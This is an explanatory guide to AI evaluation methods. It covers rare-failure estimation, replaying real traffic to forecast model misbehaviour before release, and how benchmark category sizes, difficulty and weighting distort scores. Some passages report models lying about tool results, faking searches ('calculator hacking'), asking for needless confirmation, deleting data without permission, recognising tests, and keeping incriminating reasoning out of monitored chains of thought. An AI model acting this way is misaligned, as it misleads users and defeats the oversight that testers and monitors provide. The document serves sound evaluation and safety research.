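| Copying promising partial answers | Chance of a bad answer to one prompt | The model's internal values | Early signs show which answers are heading for failure |
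| Subset simulation | Share of prompts whose responses pass a severity limit | A defined set of prompts and a severity score | Small changes to prompts can lead step by step to the failure |

A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't see the weights or internal values, so it can't use steering, retraining or copying partial answers. It can still use red-teaming to find suspicious features, measure how common they are in its logs, and apply importance sampling. How it divides its trials between requests with those features and other requests depends on how much it trusts its list of features. To halve the limit of 6 in 10,000 on unsuspected failures, for example, it would have to run 10,000 trials on other requests instead of 5,000 and see no failures.

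## Replaying real traffic before release

A developer that already runs a chatbot can test its next model on real requests. It can take recent conversations, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write one instead. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation and studied it on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They also had real conversations from after each release, so they could compare the rates of misbehavior forecast by the simulation with the actual rates.

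### How a replay works

The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to that message and discards the rest. The new model then writes the next answer, in conditions as close to the live product as the team can make them.

An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the team's list. The team adds any the audit finds, writes instructions for a grader (another language model) to detect each kind, and then freezes those instructions. The share of replayed answers that the grader flags is the forecast, which the developer can publish before release. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

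Williams and colleagues argue that replaying real traffic largely turns coverage into a problem of sample size and auditing. The developer has to replay enough conversations and notice what is wrong with the answers, but nobody has to think of the questions. For example, a replay of 100,000 requests to the company's assistant would include about ten that trigger its fault with unusual blood test units, even if no tester had thought of blood tests.

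### Forecasts and outcomes

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its hypotheses, or recorded them publicly in advance. It filed its first forecasts before the release, then improved the replay and filed new ones on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For the earlier models, it made its forecasts after the fact.

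One comparison was between replay and OpenAI's own stress tests, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Each method was used to predict whether nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common with each of three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those (92 percent), and the stress tests in 7 (54 percent). Over all 27 cases, replay was correct in 20 and the stress tests in 16.

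Three of the stress tests' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, replay is right in 9 of 10 cases and the stress tests in 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

GPT-5.4 shows more clearly why difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often a model fails in real use. The failure rate on difficult prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7 percent to zero. The team used the relationship between test results and real rates for earlier models to calculate that GPT-5.4 would give 0.7 such failing answers per 100,000, while the forecast from replaying real traffic was 12.0. The real rate was 11.4, hardly lower than GPT-5.2's.

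Replay also directly gives a rate for every category. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, with the real rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether a behavior is rare or common, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in accuracy.

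| Behavior, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

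The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, compared with 0.87 from simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

The preregistered test led to a similar conclusion. Replay was more accurate than last release's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate was steadier. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use replay only for those.

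The comparison with the stress tests favored replay (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in the stress-test estimates after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat this result as confirmation.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product or because users start sending different requests. To separate these causes, the team ran another replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages people had sent to GPT-5.4. Because the model and traffic matched real use, any difference from the real rates, apart from chance, had to come from the replay itself. The original replay used messages sent to GPT-5.2, so comparing the two replays showed the effect of the change in traffic.

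Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay generated answers with different software from the live product, a problem it has since addressed. The two errors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

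Changes in traffic still matter. In a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations, even though a sample from a longer period would be less affected by the season.

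OpenAI now uses replay routinely, though it has not always been able to check its forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 answers would break the company's harassment policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the figure at 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship model. But it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when OpenAI replayed traffic with both, so most of the drop presumably came from changes in measurement. OpenAI had changed its method so much between the two reports that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened.

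### When a model recognizes a test

A test also stops representing real use if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and label each as real use or a test. It labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of standard evaluations. The giveaways were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

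The team also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it was considering how it was being graded or monitored. These appeared in 0.12 percent of GPT-5.2's real conversations, a similar share of replayed conversations, and 62 to 76 percent of runs on two groups of tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating.

Replay is less convincing when the model works as an agent, because the developer also has to imitate the tools. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model then compared real and simulated runs side by side and tried to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from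 guessing, once the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

There is some evidence that these simulations predict real behavior. A replay of coding work inside OpenAI suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used GPT-5.6 Sol.

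OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 percent in the original work, which came from several models. Astra was also flagged less often for serious misbehavior, 34 times in 54,218 tasks compared with 73 for Sol. This gap was about as large among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so openly stated suspicion doesn't explain it, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

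OpenAI puts more weight on the side-by-side comparison, in which the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so this doesn't show whether Astra itself could detect a simulation. Reasoning about grading and monitoring, a broader measure, was almost equally common in production and simulation.

Models recognizing that they are being tested is an even bigger problem with invented scenarios. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in several of them. According to the news outlet Transformer, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often recognized the tests.

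### Replay without private logs

Outside researchers can't see a developer's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent traffic. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

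Graders use a model's chain of thought to detect misaligned actions, but outsiders usually can't see that either. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error for those categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

The method works less well for agents than these averages indicate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the analysis to two older OpenAI models and finds that errors in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations used have no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting. WildChat can therefore give outsiders a rough idea of how often a chatbot misbehaves in ordinary conversation, but it is a poor substitute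 for logs of agents at work.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, which nobody could do with private logs. They used an OpenAI model to judge the answers, and they warn that it may have favored OpenAI's other models. Using a second judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

### How far the coverage claim holds

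A larger sample solves the coverage problem only for the traffic that the developer samples. Williams and colleagues left out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, temporary chats, business customers, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. If the company excluded the same traffic and its users uploaded photos of their blood tests, replaying more conversations would never reveal the fault with unusual units.

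Each replay also covers only one answer, so it misses cases where the new model's first answer leads a user to ask for something worse. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the team considers this a possible area for improvement.

The auditing half of the claim has less evidence. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is a single, fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, the team found no new kind of misbehavior in real traffic. It calculated that this rules out any new kind occurring in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers, if the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day could still have a new kind of misbehavior more than 280 times a day.

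OpenAI tested a related system, which monitors its coding agents, by removing one known kind of misbehavior at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95 percent of the serious cases at least a medium severity rating, but it gave fewer than half of them a serious rating. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious, so they could have missed many of the rest.

Checking the forecasts after release doesn't fully test the graders, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate. If it misses half of all failures before and after release, the two rates can match exactly while both are half the true rate. The graders also need the chain of thought to reveal what a model is doing, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there.

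When an assistant gains new abilities, users also make requests that aren't in the old logs. For example, they may ask the company's assistant to edit contracts once it can open their files. Williams and colleagues studied one series of similar models and warn that their results don't show how well replay would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. Replaying a million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million, although a service with 10 million requests a day would produce that failure once a day on average. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Importance sampling could help detect rarer failures, but only those that some of the old conversations can trigger.

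### Choosing between replay and stress tests

Replay is the better choice for estimating how often a fairly common failure will occur, or for comparing an update with the model it replaces. Replaying more conversations makes the estimate more precise. A failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 answers would appear about 10 times in 100,000 replays, giving a relative error of around 32 percent. With a million replays, the error would fall to 10 percent. If an update is small and the company only wants a rough rate for a known problem, the last release's figure may be nearly as good and requires no extra testing, but it gives no warning of new problems.

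Stress tests are better than replays for testing against determined attackers, for finding severe failures too rare to appear in a replay, and for checking features that nobody has used yet. The company could replay its own logs with Models A and B to see which gives fewer bad answers, and write separate tests for dangerous drug combinations. If it then adds file access, it will have to rely on stress tests until users have sent enough file requests to replay.

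## How category size and difficulty distort scores and profiles

Few buyers can replay real traffic, so most compare models by their published benchmark scores. These scores depend on the models' answers and on how many questions each category has, how hard those questions are and how much the categories overlap. These features of a test can make a model look strong or weak at something when it isn't.

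### When question counts become weights

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Experts submitted questions on their own subjects and competed for prizes of up to $5,000. The organizers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and human reviewers chose among the rest. The organizers wanted to emphasize mathematics, but each subject's exact share depended on which questions experts submitted and which passed review.

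Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the questions and engineering 4 percent. A 10-point improvement in mathematics therefore raises the overall score by 4.1 points, while the same improvement in engineering raises it by 0.4. The shares change if evaluators leave out questions with images, as they must for models that only read text. *ReThinker* (2026) gives counts for the text-only version.

| Category | Share of full set | Text-only questions | Share of text-only set |
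|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 976 | 45% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 224 | 10% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 222 | 10% |
| Physics | 9% | 202 | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 193 | 9% |
| Chemistry, engineering and other | 20% | 341 | 16% |

Suppose one model is 10 points better than another in mathematics and 6 points worse in each of the other seven categories. It leads by about half a point on the full set and by 1.2 points on the text-only set, but trails by 4 points when all categories are weighted equally. Comparing the overall score with the equal-category average is an easy way to see how much a result depends on the number of questions in each category.

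Shortening a test doesn't necessarily change its weights. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which adapts existing benchmarks to a common testing system, describes a 249-question version of HLE with 10 percent of the questions from each category. This version is cheaper to run, but mathematics still has the most weight. For a multilingual version of MMLU, the older multiple-choice exam, the same project took 10 questions from each of 15 languages, so every language has the same weight.

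The original MMLU, with 14,042 questions, is now mainly of historical interest, since leading models had already passed 90 percent when HLE came out. Scores on HLE have risen too. GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and GPT-5 scored 25.3 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists a score of 46.9 percent without tools for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes HLE-Diamond, a newer version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions.

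Safety tests can have the same problem. Reflection tested whether Beam refuses dangerous biology requests, using 249 prompts about catastrophic harm and 149 about legitimate research that someone could exploit. Each prompt counted equally, so catastrophic harm made up 63 percent of the score. Beam refused 62.9 percent of the first group and 67.3 percent of the second, for an overall score of 64.6 percent. Weighting the two groups equally would have given 65.1 percent, a small difference because the two refusal rates were close.

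### Stated weights and effective weights

Even a deliberately chosen weight may not reflect how much a category affects the ranking. If every model scores 97 percent in a category, that category adds the same amount to every total and does not affect the ranking. A category's effective weight is the share of the differences between models' overall scores that it accounts for.

Write *w* for a category's stated weight, *a* for a model's accuracy in it and *T* for the model's total score. Across all the models in the comparison:

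Effective weight = *w* × Cov(*a*, *T*) / Var(*T*)

The variance Var(*T*) measures how much the models' totals differ. The covariance Cov(*a*, *T*) measures how strongly the category's scores rise and fall with the totals. Since *T* is the sum of *w* × *a* over the categories, the sum of *w* × Cov(*a*, *T*) is Var(*T*), so the effective weights add up to one.

Suppose two categories each have a weight of one half and their scores are uncorrelated. The typical spread between models (the standard deviation) is 1 point in the first category and 10 points in the second. The first contributes 0.5² × 1² = 0.25 to the variance of the total, and the second contributes 0.5² × 10² = 25. Their effective weights are therefore about 1 percent and 99 percent.

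Reflection's results for eight open-weight models provide a real example. All eight took HLE, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and CritPt, which tests research-level physics. An equal average of the three tests gives these effective weights:

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.0 to 93.5 | 33% | 14% |
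| HLE | 26.7 to 46.9 | 33% | 42% |
| CritPt | 3.1 to 23.4 | 33% | 44% |

GPQA Diamond has an effective weight of only 14 percent because it is close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score near the maximum. Its weight would be 5 percent if each test kept its current spread of scores but the tests were uncorrelated. The actual weight is higher because models that do well on it also do well on the other two tests, so even the 14 percent adds little new information. Leaving GPQA Diamond out doesn't reverse the order of any two models, though it leaves GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 tied.

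A very hard category can also have little effect, because a test that every model fails doesn't separate them. When HLE came out, the five models in the original comparison scored between 2.7 and 8.5 percent, and the organizers warned against reading much into small changes near zero.

A category's effective weight can be negative. In the company's test, Model A ranks first on the pooled average, but Model B is better at medical advice, so that category reduces A's lead.

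Converting scores to a common scale also changes each test's effective weight. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives 15 percent of its index to AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Models receive an Elo rating on this test, which is a score based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a 200-point Elo lead adds 1.5 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double this to 3 points, although the stated weight would still be 15 percent.

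The usual remedy for saturation is to replace the test. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index dropped three tests that top models had largely mastered.

### Benchmarks that count one skill twice

Suppose an index averages three tests with equal spreads. Two of them measure the same skill perfectly, and the third measures an unrelated one. The repeated skill has two thirds of the stated weight, but its effective weight, meaning its share of the index's variance, is 80 percent. This is because doubling a skill's weight quadruples its contribution to the variance, so the two skills contribute in a ratio of 4 to 1.

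The current Artificial Analysis index may contain some overlap of this kind. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in the coding category, has 10 percent of the weight, and Terminal-Bench-Science, in the science category, has 15 percent. In both tests, the model works by typing commands into a computer's terminal, so a model that is unusually good at this could gain in two categories and on a quarter of the whole index. The overlap is a problem only to the extent that scores reflect skill with the terminal rather than knowledge of science or programming.

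Averaging a table of published results can also count the same tasks twice. Reflection reports separate scores for Beam on the original 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and on 51 hard tasks from a revised version. These 51 probably overlap with the original set, so averaging the two scores would give them extra weight.

Questions with different category labels may still test the same skill. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analyzed 29 models' answers to HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions. They found that one general factor explained most of the pattern in the answers, while subject labels explained only 3.5 percent of the variance in that pattern's main components. Once they accounted for general ability, results on two questions from the same subject were hardly more alike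 than results on two from different subjects. They conclude that the subject scores in this subset do not warrant separate interpretations.

Only about a quarter of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for the rest. It also depends on which models the researchers compared. New models are usually better than old ones at nearly everything, which makes any two categories look related. A buyer choosing between close competitors should check the correlations among models of similar overall ability, or leave out one test at a time and recalculate the ranking.

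### Categories of unequal difficulty

Some subjects in a capability profile may have harder questions than others. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones correctly, in both law and medicine. If 80 percent of the law questions are easy but only 20 percent of the medical ones are, the model will score 86 percent in law and 59 percent in medicine, purely because of the difference in question difficulty.

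Law score = 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86

Medicine score = 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = 59

The profile shows a 27-point weakness in medicine, although the model is equally good at both subjects when the questions are equally hard. If every other model shows a similar drop, the questions are a likely cause. Giving both subjects the same mix of difficulty would remove the gap. With half easy and half hard questions, the model would score 72.5 in each.

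Evaluators need a reliable way to tell which questions are hard, because difficulty labels can mislead. Beam scored 76.5 percent on the 51 "hard" SWE-Bench Pro tasks but 66.1 percent on the original set. The hard tasks come from a revised version that excludes ambiguous tasks, so "hard" means hard relative to other tasks in that version, not relative to the original set.

#### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

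Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Write θ (theta) for a model's ability, *b* for a question's difficulty and α (alpha) for its slope, which determines how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α × (θ − *b*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, the chance rises to 95 percent on a question 2.94 units easier. The law and medicine results therefore fit a single ability level, equal to the difficulty of the hard questions and 2.94 units above that of the easy ones, so the 27-point difference does not appear in the estimated abilities.

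An evaluator doesn't know these values at first, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match which models answered which questions correctly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, every question has the same slope, so the number of correct answers contains all the information about a model's ability.

The same formula applies to whole benchmarks. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares two tests with the same difficulty but different slopes. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150 on Epoch's scale, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. In an equally weighted average of the two tests, ARC-AGI would account for 70 percent of the difference between a model at 140 and one at 150.

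The formula gives the opposite result for two much stronger models, at 170 and 180. They would differ by about half a point on ARC-AGI, where both would score over 99 percent, and by about 6 points on WeirdML. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a designer with a fixed number of questions can make them similar in difficulty to separate models well within a narrow range, or vary their difficulty to cover a wider range less precisely.

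Difficulty models that use only language models' answers cannot distinguish hard questions from a weakness that all the language models share. If every language model does badly on medical questions, for example, a difficulty model may rate those questions as hard, and the shared weakness in medicine will not appear in the profile. Epoch AI notes that its method measures how hard tasks are for language models, not for people.

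#### Rating what each question demands

In ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, a language model rates every question on written scales for what it demands, such as knowledge of a field or the amount of reasoning. The evaluator then checks how often the tested model succeeds at each level of demand. The tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

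In the law and medicine example, the ratings would show that the medical questions demand more, without using any model's results. If every model did worse on medical questions than on law questions with the same demands, their weakness in medicine would still be visible. But the ratings can be wrong, and questions may be hard for models for different reasons than they are for people.

### Peaks and troughs that come from chance

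Even when all the categories are equally difficult, chance will create an uneven profile. Suppose a test has 20 categories with 50 questions each, and a model's true accuracy is 80 percent in every one. The standard error of a category score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 points

Among 20 independent scores that follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.7 standard errors apart. The model's best category will therefore typically score about 21 points higher than its worst, even though there is no real difference between them. The test would need about 890 questions per category, or nearly 18,000 in total, to reduce the expected gap to 5 points.

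Ordinary margins of error do not fully protect against this. The 95 percent margin for one category is about 11 points either way, but with 20 categories, the chance that at least one score falls outside its margin is about 64 percent. An evaluator who wants to limit that chance to 5 percent needs a margin of about 17 points. With that margin, a score of 68 percent would not be good evidence of a weakness.

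HLE has enough questions for a fairly precise overall score but not for precise scores in its smallest categories. GPT-5's overall score of 25.3 percent has a margin of error of 1.7 points. On the roughly 100 engineering questions, a similar score would have a margin of about 8.5 points.

Asking the same questions again removes only part of the chance error in a category's score. Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, five times. The test has 100 tasks across ten professional domains. If a model has a true accuracy of 50 percent and always gives the same answer to a task, its score in an average-sized domain of ten tasks has a standard error of about 16 points, however many times it repeats them. A better check is to write new questions for the categories where the model appears weak, because a weakness that came from chance will probably disappear.

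An evaluator can also correct the profile for chance. Suppose the 20 category scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, or a variance of 64. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 32, which leaves 32 for real differences. Since half of the observed variance is due to chance, the best estimate for each category is about halfway between its score and the average. If the average is 80, a category that scored 70 gets an estimate of 75. The model may still have a weakness there, but it is probably smaller than it looked.

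### Gaps that users meet more often than an average suggests

An average over categories can also understate how often users run into a model's weaknesses. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can do, and the spans are gaps it fills by interpolating from nearby tasks. Its answers become less reliable as the spans get longer.

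Suppose the bridge alternates between 2-meter and 8-meter spans. The average span is 5 meters, but someone who walks across spends 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

Someone who requires an average gap under 6 meters would accept the bridge on the first figure and reject it on the second. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It comes from choosing the wrong weights, since the first average counts each span equally and the second counts it by its share of the walk. The same error occurs when an equal-category average gives little weight to a weak category that receives most of the requests.

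Gans's full model places tasks along a line, with the known ones at random points. Between known tasks, the correct answer follows Brownian motion, an irregular random path, and the AI makes the best possible estimate from the two nearest known answers. Its expected squared error is zero at the known tasks, is highest in the middle of a gap, and averages one sixth of the gap's length across the gap.

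The average gap a user meets is the plain average multiplied by (1 + *c*²), where *c* is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the plain average. For the bridge, *c* is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. Known tasks scattered at random have very uneven gaps, with a *c* of 1, so the average gap a user meets is twice the plain average.

This also explains why larger models could still fail in surprising ways. If a developer doubles the number of pylons in the bridge example, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters. The user makes smaller errors but still spends 80 percent of the walk on the longer spans. Someone who can see the pylons could use the short spans and avoid the long ones, so Gans argues that telling users when a model is unreliable can be valuable even if the model doesn't improve.

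The result depends on strong assumptions. Gans uses a single line for simplicity and notes that users would still encounter large gaps disproportionately often in a space with more dimensions. The assumption that requests are spread evenly over all tasks matters more. People probably ask most about subjects they also write about, so training data is likely plentiful where requests are common. Users would then encounter fewer gaps than the model predicts, and the plain average could even overstate the error.

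A test that samples real requests at random avoids the paradox because its questions fall into each gap as often as users' requests do. For curated tests, Gans recommends reporting results for the worst group of tasks as well as the average. A company could also compare its average failure rate across categories with the failure rate in real use. If the rate in real use is higher and the failures are concentrated in a few heavily used categories, equal weighting understates the problem.

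### How composite indices set their weights

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number, so its designers face all of these problems at once. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1, gives 25 percent of the total weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Within each category, it weights the tests unequally.

| Category | Test | Questions or tasks | Weight |
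|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt, hard subset | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% |

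These weights keep the largest tests from dominating. In a pooled average of all 5,156 items, the factual questions of AA-Omniscience would have 58 percent of the weight and the two coding tests together less than 4 percent. But the weights also give a few items a large effect on the index. Solving one more CritPt problem adds as much as answering 25 more HLE-Diamond questions correctly. If a model's true accuracy on such problems is 20 percent, the random choice of 40 problems for the test can typically move its index score by about 0.6 points, enough to change its rank relative to a model with a similar score.

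The four category scores also form a profile, but the categories are not equally difficult. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives Mistral Large 4 scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, with a total of 26.0. The low science score alone doesn't show that the model is worse at science than at knowledge work. A buyer would have to compare it with other models' science scores.

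According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. It uses the item response formula, with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, to find the ability that best explains each model's results. The index has no fixed weights. Benchmarks near a model's level provide the most information about it, and noisy benchmarks count for less, so saturated tests lose influence automatically.

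The main reason to fit an index this way is that most models have scores on only some of the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, so a plain average would have compared models on different tests. The estimated difficulties put those results on one scale. But Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet.

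A single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. These differences are weak evidence that the companies behind the models specialize in different abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the single-number method to estimate four abilities for each model.

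A fitted index still depends on which benchmarks it includes. The program treats every score as separate evidence, so ten similar coding tests would pull a model's estimated ability toward its coding ability, while subjects with no benchmarks have no effect. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to make a separate cybersecurity version. It also publishes versions for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does better on mathematics than its other results would suggest. Because Epoch scales these versions to rise at the same overall pace, they cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

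Weighting categories equally is the simplest method and the easiest to check, but the result depends on how the designer draws the categories. In an index with four categories, splitting coding into Python and JavaScript would raise coding's total stated weight from 25 to 40 percent without adding any questions. Small categories also add more noise, because a question in a 50-question category counts ten times as much as one in a 500-question category.

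| Method | Who or what sets the weights | Effect of a saturated test | Effect of overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | The designers, by category and test | Its influence falls, but its stated weight stays until they replace it | The shared skill counts more than once |
| Epoch's fitted index | The fitted slopes, difficulties and noise levels | It says little about strong models and the fit largely ignores it | The shared skill counts more than once |
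| Equal weighting by category | The way the designer draws the categories | Its influence falls, but its stated weight stays | The shared skill counts once if the tests share a category |

A buyer who disagrees with fixed weights can replace them. If 70 percent of a firm's work is office work and the rest is split evenly among the other three categories, using those shares as weights raises Mistral Large 4's score from 26.0 to 34.8. Epoch's index has no weights to change in this way, but Epoch's website lets users build a version from benchmarks they choose.

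## Weighting categories by the harm of a failure

A firm that weights an index's categories by their share of its own work still counts every mistake as equally bad. To measure risk, it also has to estimate how much harm each kind of failure would do.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average harm per request. Write *d* for a category's share of requests, *r* for the model's failure rate in it and *s* for the severity of a failure. Summing over all the categories:

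Expected loss = Σ *d* × *r* × *s*

Suppose the company with the public assistant decides that a failure in medical advice is 20 times as bad as any other failure.

| Category | Share of requests | Severity | A's failure rate | A's loss | B's failure rate | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 15% | 1 | 10% | 0.015 | 20% | 0.030 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 1 | 20% | 0.020 | 25% | 0.025 |
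| Writing | 55% | 1 | 30% | 0.165 | 15% | 0.083 |
| Medical advice | 20% | 20 | 40% | 1.600 | 10% | 0.400 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.80** | | **0.54** |

Medical errors make up 89 percent of Model A's loss, although only a fifth of requests are medical. Model B was already ahead on the traffic-weighted average, and weighting errors by severity widens its lead.

For the software firm, where 80 percent of requests are for coding, weighting by severity does change which model ranks first. Model A fails on 14 percent of the firm's requests and Model B on 19 percent, but with the same severities, A's loss is 0.65 per request and B's is 0.32. B is the safer choice as long as a medical error is more than about 3.7 times as bad as any other error.

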